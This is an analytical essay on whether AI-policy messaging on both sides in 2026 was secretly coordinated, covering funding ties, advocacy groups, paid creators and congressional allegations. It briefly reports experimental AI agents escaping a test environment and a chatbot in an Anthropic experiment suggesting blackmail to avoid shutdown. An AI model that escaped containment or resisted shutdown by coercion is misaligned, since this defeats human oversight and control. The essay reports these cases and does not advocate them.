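The same caution applies to claims that AI companies conspired. Three of the four rivals who endorsed a slowdown within nine hours were replying to the fourth, so the timing alone does not show that they coordinated.

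### How to test for a hidden organiser

A better study would choose its accounts before looking at the attacks. A researcher could list every account above a certain size, on any side, that posted regularly about AI policy in May 2026, and then see which ones used the nine lines of attack in September. Two people should classify the posts without knowing who wrote them.

The baseline could come from earlier events. According to The Times of Israel, Anthropic called in early June for developers to slow down or pause, and Altman suggested in late July that they might have to. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also signed a petition asking the government to help pace development. For each account, the researcher could measure the share of posts about AI that attacked safety advocates after each event and compare it with the share in September.

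If the share rose more among accounts with industry ties than among conservative accounts without them, the extra rise might reflect an organised effort, or just that people with a financial stake in AI care more about it.

A researcher would need posting times accurate to the minute, which can be recovered from the ID of each post on X. A single burst on 14 September would be weak evidence of coordination, since Trump was posting all day. The evidence would be stronger if the same accounts repeatedly introduced the same new argument within a few minutes of one another, particularly on days with no news about AI. The researcher would also have to adjust for how much each account posts, as Silva and colleagues did.

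Two phrases from September could help a researcher trace how talking points spread. If an account with no official role posted the Pentagon's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", before 12:31 p.m. on 14 September, its owner either invented the phrase or had seen it in advance. The second phrase is the adviser's line about putting "shrimp over families", which Axios made public on 24 September. Anyone who used those words in the few days before that may have read the memo or talked to someone who had. The adviser could also have taken the line from X, so the researcher would need to find its earliest use. It would be better evidence than the phrase alone if several accounts had repeated one of the memo's factual mistakes before 24 September.

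Tracked links could help show whether any of the critics were paid. Seven weeks after Johnston's analysis, Dowdell published his data on the influencers who had shared Urban Legend's links in campaigns about AI. Comparing those names with the accounts Johnston analyzed would take an afternoon. A match would show that a critic was probably taking money for posts about AI around that time, and the dates and addresses of the links would show whether any of the money was for the September attacks. The lack of a match would not clear anyone, because a sponsor can pay for a post that contains no link.

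Journalists may also be able to obtain some internal records. Under the Freedom of Information Act, they can request the Pentagon's emails about its slogan, although the department can withhold some of them. The law does not cover the president's closest staff. An email sending the slogan to podcasters and influencers on the morning of 14 September, with a time to post it, would come close to proving that those who complied had been directed. An email sending it only to the White House press office would show ordinary cooperation within a government.

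### What is public and what is alleged

Nobody disputes that federal officials attacked effective altruism together. Trump, Michael and the Pentagon did so openly, and the White House spread the Pentagon's message. Sacks and political groups allied with the administration made similar arguments under their own names. This open alliance was lawful as long as it stopped short of the retaliation and coercion that the First Amendment forbids.

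Attacks made openly can still be harmful and unfair. A president who describes people's warnings as part of a "SICK conspiracy" may frighten their donors and employers even if he doesn't order anyone to act. The advocates can object to that without claiming that hidden organisers are behind it.

The further allegation is that someone directed critics who appeared to be independent. Johnston's evidence makes it very likely that people with industry and White House ties supplied a large part of the backlash. It gives little reason to think that anyone was instructing Roemmele, Adams or the thousands of people with smaller accounts. His word "concerted" could describe either situation, and readers who take it to mean secret instructions will believe more than he established.

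Johnston also wrote that some tabloid articles looked as if someone might have planted them. That is possible, since publicists offer stories to newspapers every day. The *New York Post* called effective altruism a "wacky cult", and the *Daily Caller* wrote of "The AI Doomsday Cartel". But both outlets are conservative and the president had just made the subject news, so they could have written these phrases without a publicist's help. A pitch to either newsroom from Leading the Future or the White House would be relevant, but reporters would still have decided what to do with it.

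### October to early December

The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public about AI. Forlini thought that hostility to AI had grown since the administration's campaign began, and cited a September Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But one poll can't show a change, and Americans had also just heard the heads of the largest AI companies call for a slower pace, so it's unclear whether the figure would have been higher or lower without the campaign.

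Effective altruism got more attention than at any time since the collapse of FTX. Jamil's post cites polling by *The Economist*, in which a majority of those familiar with the movement's ideas supported it. People who know those ideas are unlikely to be typical of the public, so the result is little evidence of how Trump voters now react to the word "altruism". Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement was "on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at its New York conference in mid-October. He also objected to treating effective altruism and AI safety as the same thing, because for years much more of the movement's money has gone to global health and development than to AI safety.

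Criticism from other directions continued. In October, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine *The New Republic*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. In November, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that effective altruists were too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. This was almost the opposite of Trump's complaint, so the White House is unlikely to have ordered the article.

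Trump's position softened, though not steadily. On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, he signed voluntary commitments with AI companies. In early November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. These remarks are closer to what he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September than to what he posted the next day.

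On 3 December the White House announced that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Amodei had proposed outside scrutiny of AI companies in September, and the critics of METR had attacked the kind of organisation that might carry it out. If the White House had been directing those critics, it later accepted a version of the idea they opposed. It is at least as likely that the critics were speaking for themselves.

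## The charge that AI safety advocacy is itself an orchestrated campaign

In September 2026, President Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, a crude version of a charge that critics had spent years assembling from public records. At its strongest, the charge is that a few rich donors who fear AI fund research into its dangers, as well as advisers in government, reporters, video creators and the campaign groups that cite all of them. A voter who hears the same warning from a scientist, a journalist and a former member of Congress may think they reached it separately, although one foundation chose to support all three. Some of these donors also invested early in Anthropic, which could gain from rules that hold back its competitors.

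All of this could be true without anyone giving a secret order. Several advocates with a common funder should count for less than the same number of independent ones. But many of the charge's promoters also claim that somebody planned the warnings, which requires evidence of a plan.

### From grant lists to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who accused effective altruism of a bait-and-switch, did much of the early work on this charge. In 2023 she started the newsletter AI Panic, and that December she estimated that effective altruist donors had given about half a billion dollars to organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She could add up the grants because Open Philanthropy and other funders published them.

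David Sacks made a similar argument while working in the White House. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

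Dario Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic's models were not politically biased and that the company supported both start-ups and American leadership in AI, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had backed, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements.

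That exemption is good evidence against Sacks's claim about start-ups. It is weaker evidence on whether Anthropic hoped to burden OpenAI and Google, since the law covers all three companies. As for the charge of fear-mongering, Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so he did not invent the worry to protect the company, though he may have noticed later that it suited the company's business.

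Sacks also blamed what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The same article reports evidence against this explanation from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety. The foundation found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships. If the donors had manufactured the public's unease, one would expect people to worry most about what the donors fear most.

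The conservative Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a "$43 billion pipeline" of money from effective altruists and people connected to Anthropic, the largest figure in the dispute. Donors have already given only $5.9 billion of this. The other $37.8 billion, about 86% of the total, is pledged, and a pledge to give money away does not commit it to AI policy. The report also counts more than $611 million in political giving, nearly all of it to one side. However, Moskovitz was already a large Democratic donor in 2016, long before AI regulation became an election issue.

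The New York Post cited the $5.9 billion as evidence that "doomers have been spending a fortune". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the newspaper's account deceptive. The figure is misleading as a measure of spending on AI, because much more of effective altruism's money has gone to global health and development than to AI.

The day after Trump's posts, Fox News reported that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI (Mizell, 2026, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*). That would be several times what Leading the Future says it has raised. But Coefficient Giving also pays for technical research, so the two sums do not measure the same activity.

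Two days after Fox, the Washington Examiner published its article on "independent" groups with links to Anthropic's allies, and the Stanford Review followed on 29 October. Coxon's resignation and the president's posts gave conservative editors a reason to look up who funds AI safety. That is enough to explain why three outlets made much the same charge against much the same people within seven weeks, although the pattern could itself look like a campaign.

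### Published grants and overlapping staff

The advocates do have financial links to Anthropic. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn fund many of the groups that warn about AI, and both invested early in the company, which is why Crozier put the word "independent" in quotation marks. A reader who sees a safety group praise Anthropic should know that the group's main donor has had a stake in the company.

The word "allies" can still be misleading, because it covers people who own shares, people who give grants and people who merely agree with the company. Coefficient Giving declined to comment to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Tallinn did not respond. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI development, told the newspaper that advocates' warnings were not meant to help AI companies. But he saw a "real risk" that many advocates were "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to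 propose anything that would hurt the companies too much. This is more plausible than a secret plan, and evidence for it would be a policy that safety groups supported until Anthropic objected.

Critics also suspected that Anthropic would hide its political money. Federal contractors may not contribute to federal election campaigns, and the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* described how Anthropic could avoid the ban by giving anonymously to Public First, which could pass the money to super PACs. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the newspaper that earmarking the money for a super PAC would break the law. Anthropic announced its gifts rather than making them anonymously, and it barred their use in elections. Only Public First Action's accounts could show whether it has kept the money separate.

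The most detailed claim about staff is by Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang alleges "a premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown that the government would impose, and starts with three events in July 2026:

- *21 July.* OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped from a test environment.
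- *23 July.* Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, each introduced a bill on advanced AI in the House of Representatives.
- *28 July.* About 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

Wang notes that Anthropic ranks second among the sources of Lieu's campaign money and first among Obernolte's. Such rankings combine gifts from a company's employees and its political committee, because companies may not give to candidates. They show that people at Anthropic support both men. The speed of the bills adds little evidence of orchestration, since Wang describes Obernolte's as an amended version of an existing bill, and legislators often hold drafts until an event draws attention to them.

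The letter acknowledged organisational support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode. Wang connects Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, to effective altruism. Hedley spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. He has also used the name Michael Page and is apparently the former OpenAI employee who challenged Kwon's account of the subpoenas. Adler had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and given money to the Jobs and Democracy super PAC.

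Given these connections, the letter's organisers very likely knew people in the movement, but some of the connections are weak. FTX collapsed in 2022, so its money reached Longview more than a year before Hedley became a director in 2024. The Roots of Progress Institute promotes technological progress, so it is an unlikely source of a push for a slowdown. Adler had also worked at OpenAI, which is a more obvious reason for his opinions about its agents.

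The letter is consistent with groups openly working together in response to the same event. Its organisers named the groups that helped them, and two companies had just disclosed an alarming event that no advocate had caused. To show that the effort was premeditated, Wang would need evidence of a plan made before 21 July, such as a draft of the letter or a list of employees to approach. Even an early draft would have an ordinary explanation, because Anthropic had publicly called for a slowdown in June.

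### Who founded Humans First

Humans First is a better example for the critics, because it did not advertise its origins. It calls itself a "nonpartisan social movement" that puts AI's future "in the hands of everyday people", and it holds town hall meetings. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California and set up a companion lobbying organisation two months later. The Dossier found neither man on the group's website. Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, was first a co-founder and later a senior fellow.

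The Future of Life Institute had helped bring Allen into this coalition. Citing The Verge, The Dossier says that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, invited Allen to a private meeting in Manhattan and then to a conference in New Orleans in January 2026. About 90 political and civic leaders at the conference worked on what became the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions.

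The declaration's supporters signed under their own names, so their alliance is open. The Dossier also accepts that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI may be genuine, saying the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them." Persuading people who already agree to sign the same document is ordinary politics.

Omitting the founders' names is harder to defend. People deciding whether to join a movement of "everyday people" would reasonably want to know that two professionals from an AI safety nonprofit had started it. If the group left the names out to keep conservatives from noticing the connection, this is a mild form of astroturfing, but The Dossier has no message showing why they were left out. It also quotes no reply from Zhang or Agarwal.

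The Dossier's evidence about money is weaker than its headline suggests. The Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, but The Dossier traces none of it to Humans First. It also reports that nearly all the early followers of Humans First's Instagram account were staff of effective altruist groups. The first followers of almost any new organisation are its founders' colleagues, so a count from a year later would be more informative. Records of who pays for the town halls, who attends them and whether members can change the group's policies would show whether Humans First has become a movement or is still a project of its founders.

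The Dossier's most serious accusation is that Humans First is a "censorship vehicle", but this is also its least supported. The article mentions town halls and state bills on AI rights, but doesn't quote any proposal from the group to control what AI systems may say.

Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, wrote an article about Humans First that Sacks promoted on X. Schachtel also advises Innovation Council Action, and Urban Legend's influencers promoted his articles. These ties do not make his account of the incorporation papers wrong, and anyone can check the papers. But his readers have as much reason to ask who supports his work as visitors to Humans First's website have to ask who founded the group.

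### Payments to video creators

Safety groups also pay online creators, and they have told reporters so. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the institute had funded 30 projects since launching a digital media accelerator in 2025. The institute's application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, compared with the $10 million or more that Build American AI planned to spend on advertisements in its first months.

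ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, sponsors videos by established creators. Its own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration had 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored of the popular science programme SciShow had 1.8 million. These figures support the critics' claim that money has greatly increased the advocates' audience, but they don't measure how many viewers changed their minds.

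Hank Green, the host of SciShow, took a sponsor's money without adopting its opinion. He told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he took several points of view seriously. A sponsor who controlled what Green said about AI would probably not have approved that statement. Green had also interviewed critics of the AI companies' hype in unsponsored videos.

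The Frame Fellowship requires its creators to devote 60% of their posts over eight weeks to AI's effects on society, including subjects such as workplace automation as well as catastrophe. This is a documented instruction about subject matter, whereas the Tarbell Center promises not to direct its journalists' coverage. The requirement does not dictate a conclusion, but the fellowship also brings creators to Berkeley to hear from people who fear AI could cause human extinction, which is likely to influence some of them.

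Whether these arrangements count as undisclosed payment depends on each video. If the creator clearly names the sponsor, the arrangement is closer to an open alliance in which one side pays the other. Build American AI's influencers labelled their videos as advertisements without naming the sponsor, and a researcher could check the safety groups' videos for the same omission. The sponsors were open with a newspaper, but that would not inform a viewer who saw only an unlabelled video.

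Exaggeration is a separate problem. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said one of his videos did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it drew 10 million views. The video was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down, and he based the new title on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. His account is good evidence that creators have an incentive to choose the most frightening title available, but it is not evidence of coordination, because YouTube rewards that choice whether or not anyone pays for the video.

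### Whether Jacob Coxon had organised help

Critics made two claims about Coxon's resignation: that he had long belonged to the effective altruism movement, and that a public relations firm had arranged his interviews. Ben Goertzel made the first claim a week after the resignation, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Goertzel is an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and rejects the view that it will probably destroy humanity.

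Goertzel found that Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in technology and politics. The college has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. He also cited the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits, as his source that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation in 2022. He warned that the exact figure was "online gossip" because records of individual recipients no longer seemed to be public.

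If this is right, Coxon worried about AI before he worked on it, and news reports that presented him as a programmer who had just become alarmed were misleading. But his background is weak evidence that anyone organised his resignation. Many people at AI companies who care about safety have some connection to effective altruism, so one would expect to find that connection whether the resignation was sincere or organised. A scholarship in 2022 also gives a foundation no control over what its recipient writes in 2026.

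The "playbook" in Goertzel's title is largely the career advice of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist nonprofit that for years openly encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Goertzel thought Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt, and noted that Coxon had left two months before the shares vested. Giving up shares is good evidence of sincerity, but sincerity doesn't rule out planning an announcement with friends.

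Evidence of such planning would have to come from the people who arranged the publicity. On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) copied the Pirate Wires announcement to the conservative forum Free Republic. Pirate Wires said Coxon had insisted he was not working with any outside organisation. It also cited a source with "direct knowledge" who said the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

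The report about the firm booking Soares matters more than the one about Coxon. Anyone whose posts reached 100 million people overnight might hire a publicist the next morning, and a denial Coxon made before then could have been true at the time. If the firm booked Soares beforehand, however, someone there must have known the date and prepared to use it. That would be much better evidence of coordination than anything in Goertzel's article, although it would not show that the firm or its clients had asked Coxon to resign.

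Pirate Wires did not name its sources, and its announcement contains no reply from Coxon or DEY. Soares often gave interviews because he had co-written a book about AI and extinction, so some could have coincided with the resignation by chance. The firm's emails to television producers would settle whether the timing was planned. A message from before 8 September offering Soares as a guest to discuss a forthcoming resignation would prove advance planning, while an ordinary offer to discuss his book would not. Any contract between Coxon and the firm would show when the arrangement began and who paid.

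Some organised media help is plausible, but a planned resignation is unproven until such records appear. Hiring a publicist is normal and lawful. The most damaging part of the report is that Coxon may have denied hiring one, because people judged how far to trust him partly by his claim that he was acting alone.

### The allegation that China is behind the opposition

Some Republicans in Congress made the graver accusation that opponents of AI data centres were serving a foreign government. On 23 September 2026 two House committees asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to investigate several nonprofits. *Letter to IRS to investigate and revoke tax exempt status*, a summary by ICNL, which tracks nonprofit law, quotes the committees' claim that these organisations were "peddling disinformation campaigns against U.S. data center construction". *China ‘throwing gasoline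 on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) identifies the lawmakers as Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, who chair the committees on taxation and China.

Smith told NOTUS that "we've tracked down Chinese money" in groups that organise protests against data centres (*Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*). He and Moolenaar, both committee chairmen, had already been pursuing some nonprofits for months. In April, they asked the Treasury and the IRS to examine organisations with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (2026).

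Much of the money in question comes from Neville Roy Singham, an American who made his fortune in software and lives in Shanghai. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairman Smith Reasserts Demands for CCP-Linked Non-Profits to Comply with Committee Oversight* (2026) covers letters to the left-wing organisations BreakThrough News, Tricontinental and The People's Forum. Smith wrote that one of the organisations received over $20 million from Singham and his wife between 2017 and 2022, through shell companies and funds that hide the original donor.

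Singham has denied taking instructions from any government. The hidden route of the money is a fair reason to investigate, but an American businessman's wealth is not Chinese government money just because he lives in China. The payments Smith described ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so Singham could hardly have made them to stop the data centres that companies built in response to its success.

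The committees cited a report on actual Chinese activity, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on 10 June. OpenAI had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Users in the first cluster generated comments and images that blamed data centres for raising families' electricity bills. Users in the second criticised American tariffs, and OpenAI linked them to probable fake accounts that spread a false story about a leak of ChatGPT users' data.

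OpenAI "found no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the first operation's own activity, meaning no sign that the posts had spread to a real audience. OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if the public saw opposition to them as foreign propaganda, so this admission is more credible than a claim of great influence would have been. The company also wrote that the operators had tried to exploit Americans' existing concerns about energy prices.

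Before OpenAI published its findings, some Republicans had asked the FBI to investigate whether China had a role in opposition to data centres. Collins (2026), in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*, pointed out that Republicans led 55% of that opposition. A politician can repeat foreign propaganda without knowing it, but local officials of both parties have obvious reasons to worry about power, water and land.

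OpenAI's report documents fake accounts with almost no audience. The request to the IRS concerns real organisations that can bring people to a protest, but that does not show how much of the opposition depends on them or that Beijing told them to protest.

Neither document ties an AI safety group to Beijing. The committees named socialist media, research and political groups, not groups that warn about losing control of AI. Many safety advocates also want strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is why Nvidia has complained about "doomers". If the Chinese government secretly directed these advocates, it would be supporting a policy that hurts its own AI companies. China could still welcome an AI slowdown in the United States, or promote an advocate's posts without the advocate's knowledge.

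The request could also create problems for the administration. In a letter to the Treasury and the IRS on 2 September, members of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) noted that federal law forbids senior executive officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. Wilful violations carry up to five years in prison. The senators were writing about a reported plan to target left-leaning nonprofits, not about AI. The ban covers the executive branch, so Smith and Moolenaar could lawfully write to the IRS, but it would apply to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent if he passed on their request for an audit of a named group.

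### The earlier theory of a "censorship industrial complex"

Sacks's phrase resembles the slightly older "censorship industrial complex," a theory that alleges government agencies, universities, nonprofits and technology companies worked together to suppress conservative speech under the pretext of fighting disinformation. One of its main promoters is the Foundation for Freedom Online, run by Mike Benz, a former State Department official. The foundation's September 2026 article on AI safety makes the comparison openly.

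In that article, the Foundation for Freedom Online describes AI safety as a "reinforcing system" in which AI companies commission tests, safety groups interpret alarming results, donors subsidise journalists who report them, and the resulting fear strengthens demands for more testers and regulators. This describes well how people in a field with few funders can come to believe their own publicity. But the same cycle would operate if the dangers were real, because people who found them would also publish their findings and ask for rules. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether the test results are correct, and a map of who knows whom doesn't show that.

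The foundation's main example of someone who connects the two fields is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he suggested to Facebook's Oversight Board that the company could delay Trump's posts or limit how often he posted, instead of banning him or simply restoring his account. Two years later he joined a committee that advised OpenAI on ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. His career shows that one person worked on both subjects, but it is an awkward example of a movement against the AI industry because the grants came from OpenAI.

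O'Neil (2026), writing in the conservative Daily Signal in May, used a longer chain of association against Anthropic. He argued that the company works with four branches of the censorship industrial complex, each with ties to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremism and which many conservatives accuse of smearing them. Almost any large company would have some connection to the center through an intermediary, so the chain is weak evidence of how Anthropic designs Claude.

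The theory about censorship also began with real contacts. Federal officials did report posts to social media companies, as the records in *Murthy v. Missouri* showed, but the theory's promoters often treated contact as control. During the 2020 election, a project led by Stanford University reported fewer than 5,000 links to the platforms, which acted on about a third of them. After the election, its researchers counted 22 million tweets in a study of how rumours had spread. Promoters of the theory said the project had helped to censor those 22 million tweets. The $43 billion figure involves a similar mistake, because it is the size of a broad category but is used to describe a much smaller activity.

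The theory became policy even though the evidence for it was weak. In March 2023 the journalists Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger presented it to a House subcommittee, using internal records from Twitter. The subcommittee subpoenaed researchers, activists sued some of them, and in 2024 Stanford wound down much of the research group involved. Trump signed an executive order on "ending federal censorship" on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration then stopped federal work against election falsehoods, closed a State Department office that countered foreign disinformation and cancelled research grants.

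The charge against AI safety groups has followed some of the same path, from newsletters to the president's posts. But it has had less effect on policy so far, and the White House's agreement with AI companies to use outside auditors is evidence against a strong effect. The subjects also differ, since most safety laws concern tests, plans and incident reports, while disinformation researchers dealt directly with what people could say. Still, the foundation's concern has some basis. Some safety rules do limit what an AI system will tell its users, such as how to make a biological weapon, and whoever sets those limits will have some power over what people can learn from AI.

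### Whether safety advocates meet the same standard

People who defend AI safety groups often object that a shared donor is not evidence of a plot, but some of them apply that standard less strictly to their opponents. PauseAI wrote that the ownership of Acutus appeared to lead back to OpenAI, although nobody had shown that it did. In September, critics of the administration told Forlini that its attack on effective altruism was a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. This claim about motive needs the same kind of evidence as Sacks's claim that Anthropic's warnings are a strategy.

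Johnston, in his analysis of the September backlash, and Wang, in his article on the slowdown letter, both inferred coordination partly from people's ties to one camp and a burst of activity after a public event. A reader who accepts that inference from one of them should accept it from the other. Johnston did more to test his conclusion, since he reported that some prominent critics had no known ties to the industry. But neither man had evidence that anyone was instructed or paid to take part in the activity he described.

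The same standard of evidence can lead to different verdicts on the two sides. Leading the Future admitted that a contractor had used a fake newsroom, and a marketing agency offered a journalist money on behalf of Build American AI. Nobody has produced comparable evidence of hidden operations by safety groups, although the report about Coxon's publicist could qualify if documents support it.

How much is known about each side's funding also depends on what that side discloses. Weiss-Blatt, Wang and the Bull Moose Project could count grants because Coefficient Giving and others publish so many of them. Nobody can compile a similar list of Build American AI's donors. A longer list of grants to safety groups than of gifts to their opponents may therefore reflect a difference in secrecy more than in organisation.

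Transformer asked Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, to comment on its article *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. Leamer used the safety side's openness about its funding, replying that Transformer's backers were "committed to an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Transformer printed the accusation with a link to its full list of donors. Leamer was right about who had funded Transformer, but the question was about the nonprofit's spending.

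In elections, however, the safety side has been more secretive than its opponents. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this, pointing out that Leading the Future's super PAC names all its donors and that Build American AI is not the network's main election tool. The safety groups' super PACs, by contrast, get much of their money through Public First Action. Advocates who want to know who pays for Build American AI's videos have the same reason to ask who pays for Public First's election advertisements.
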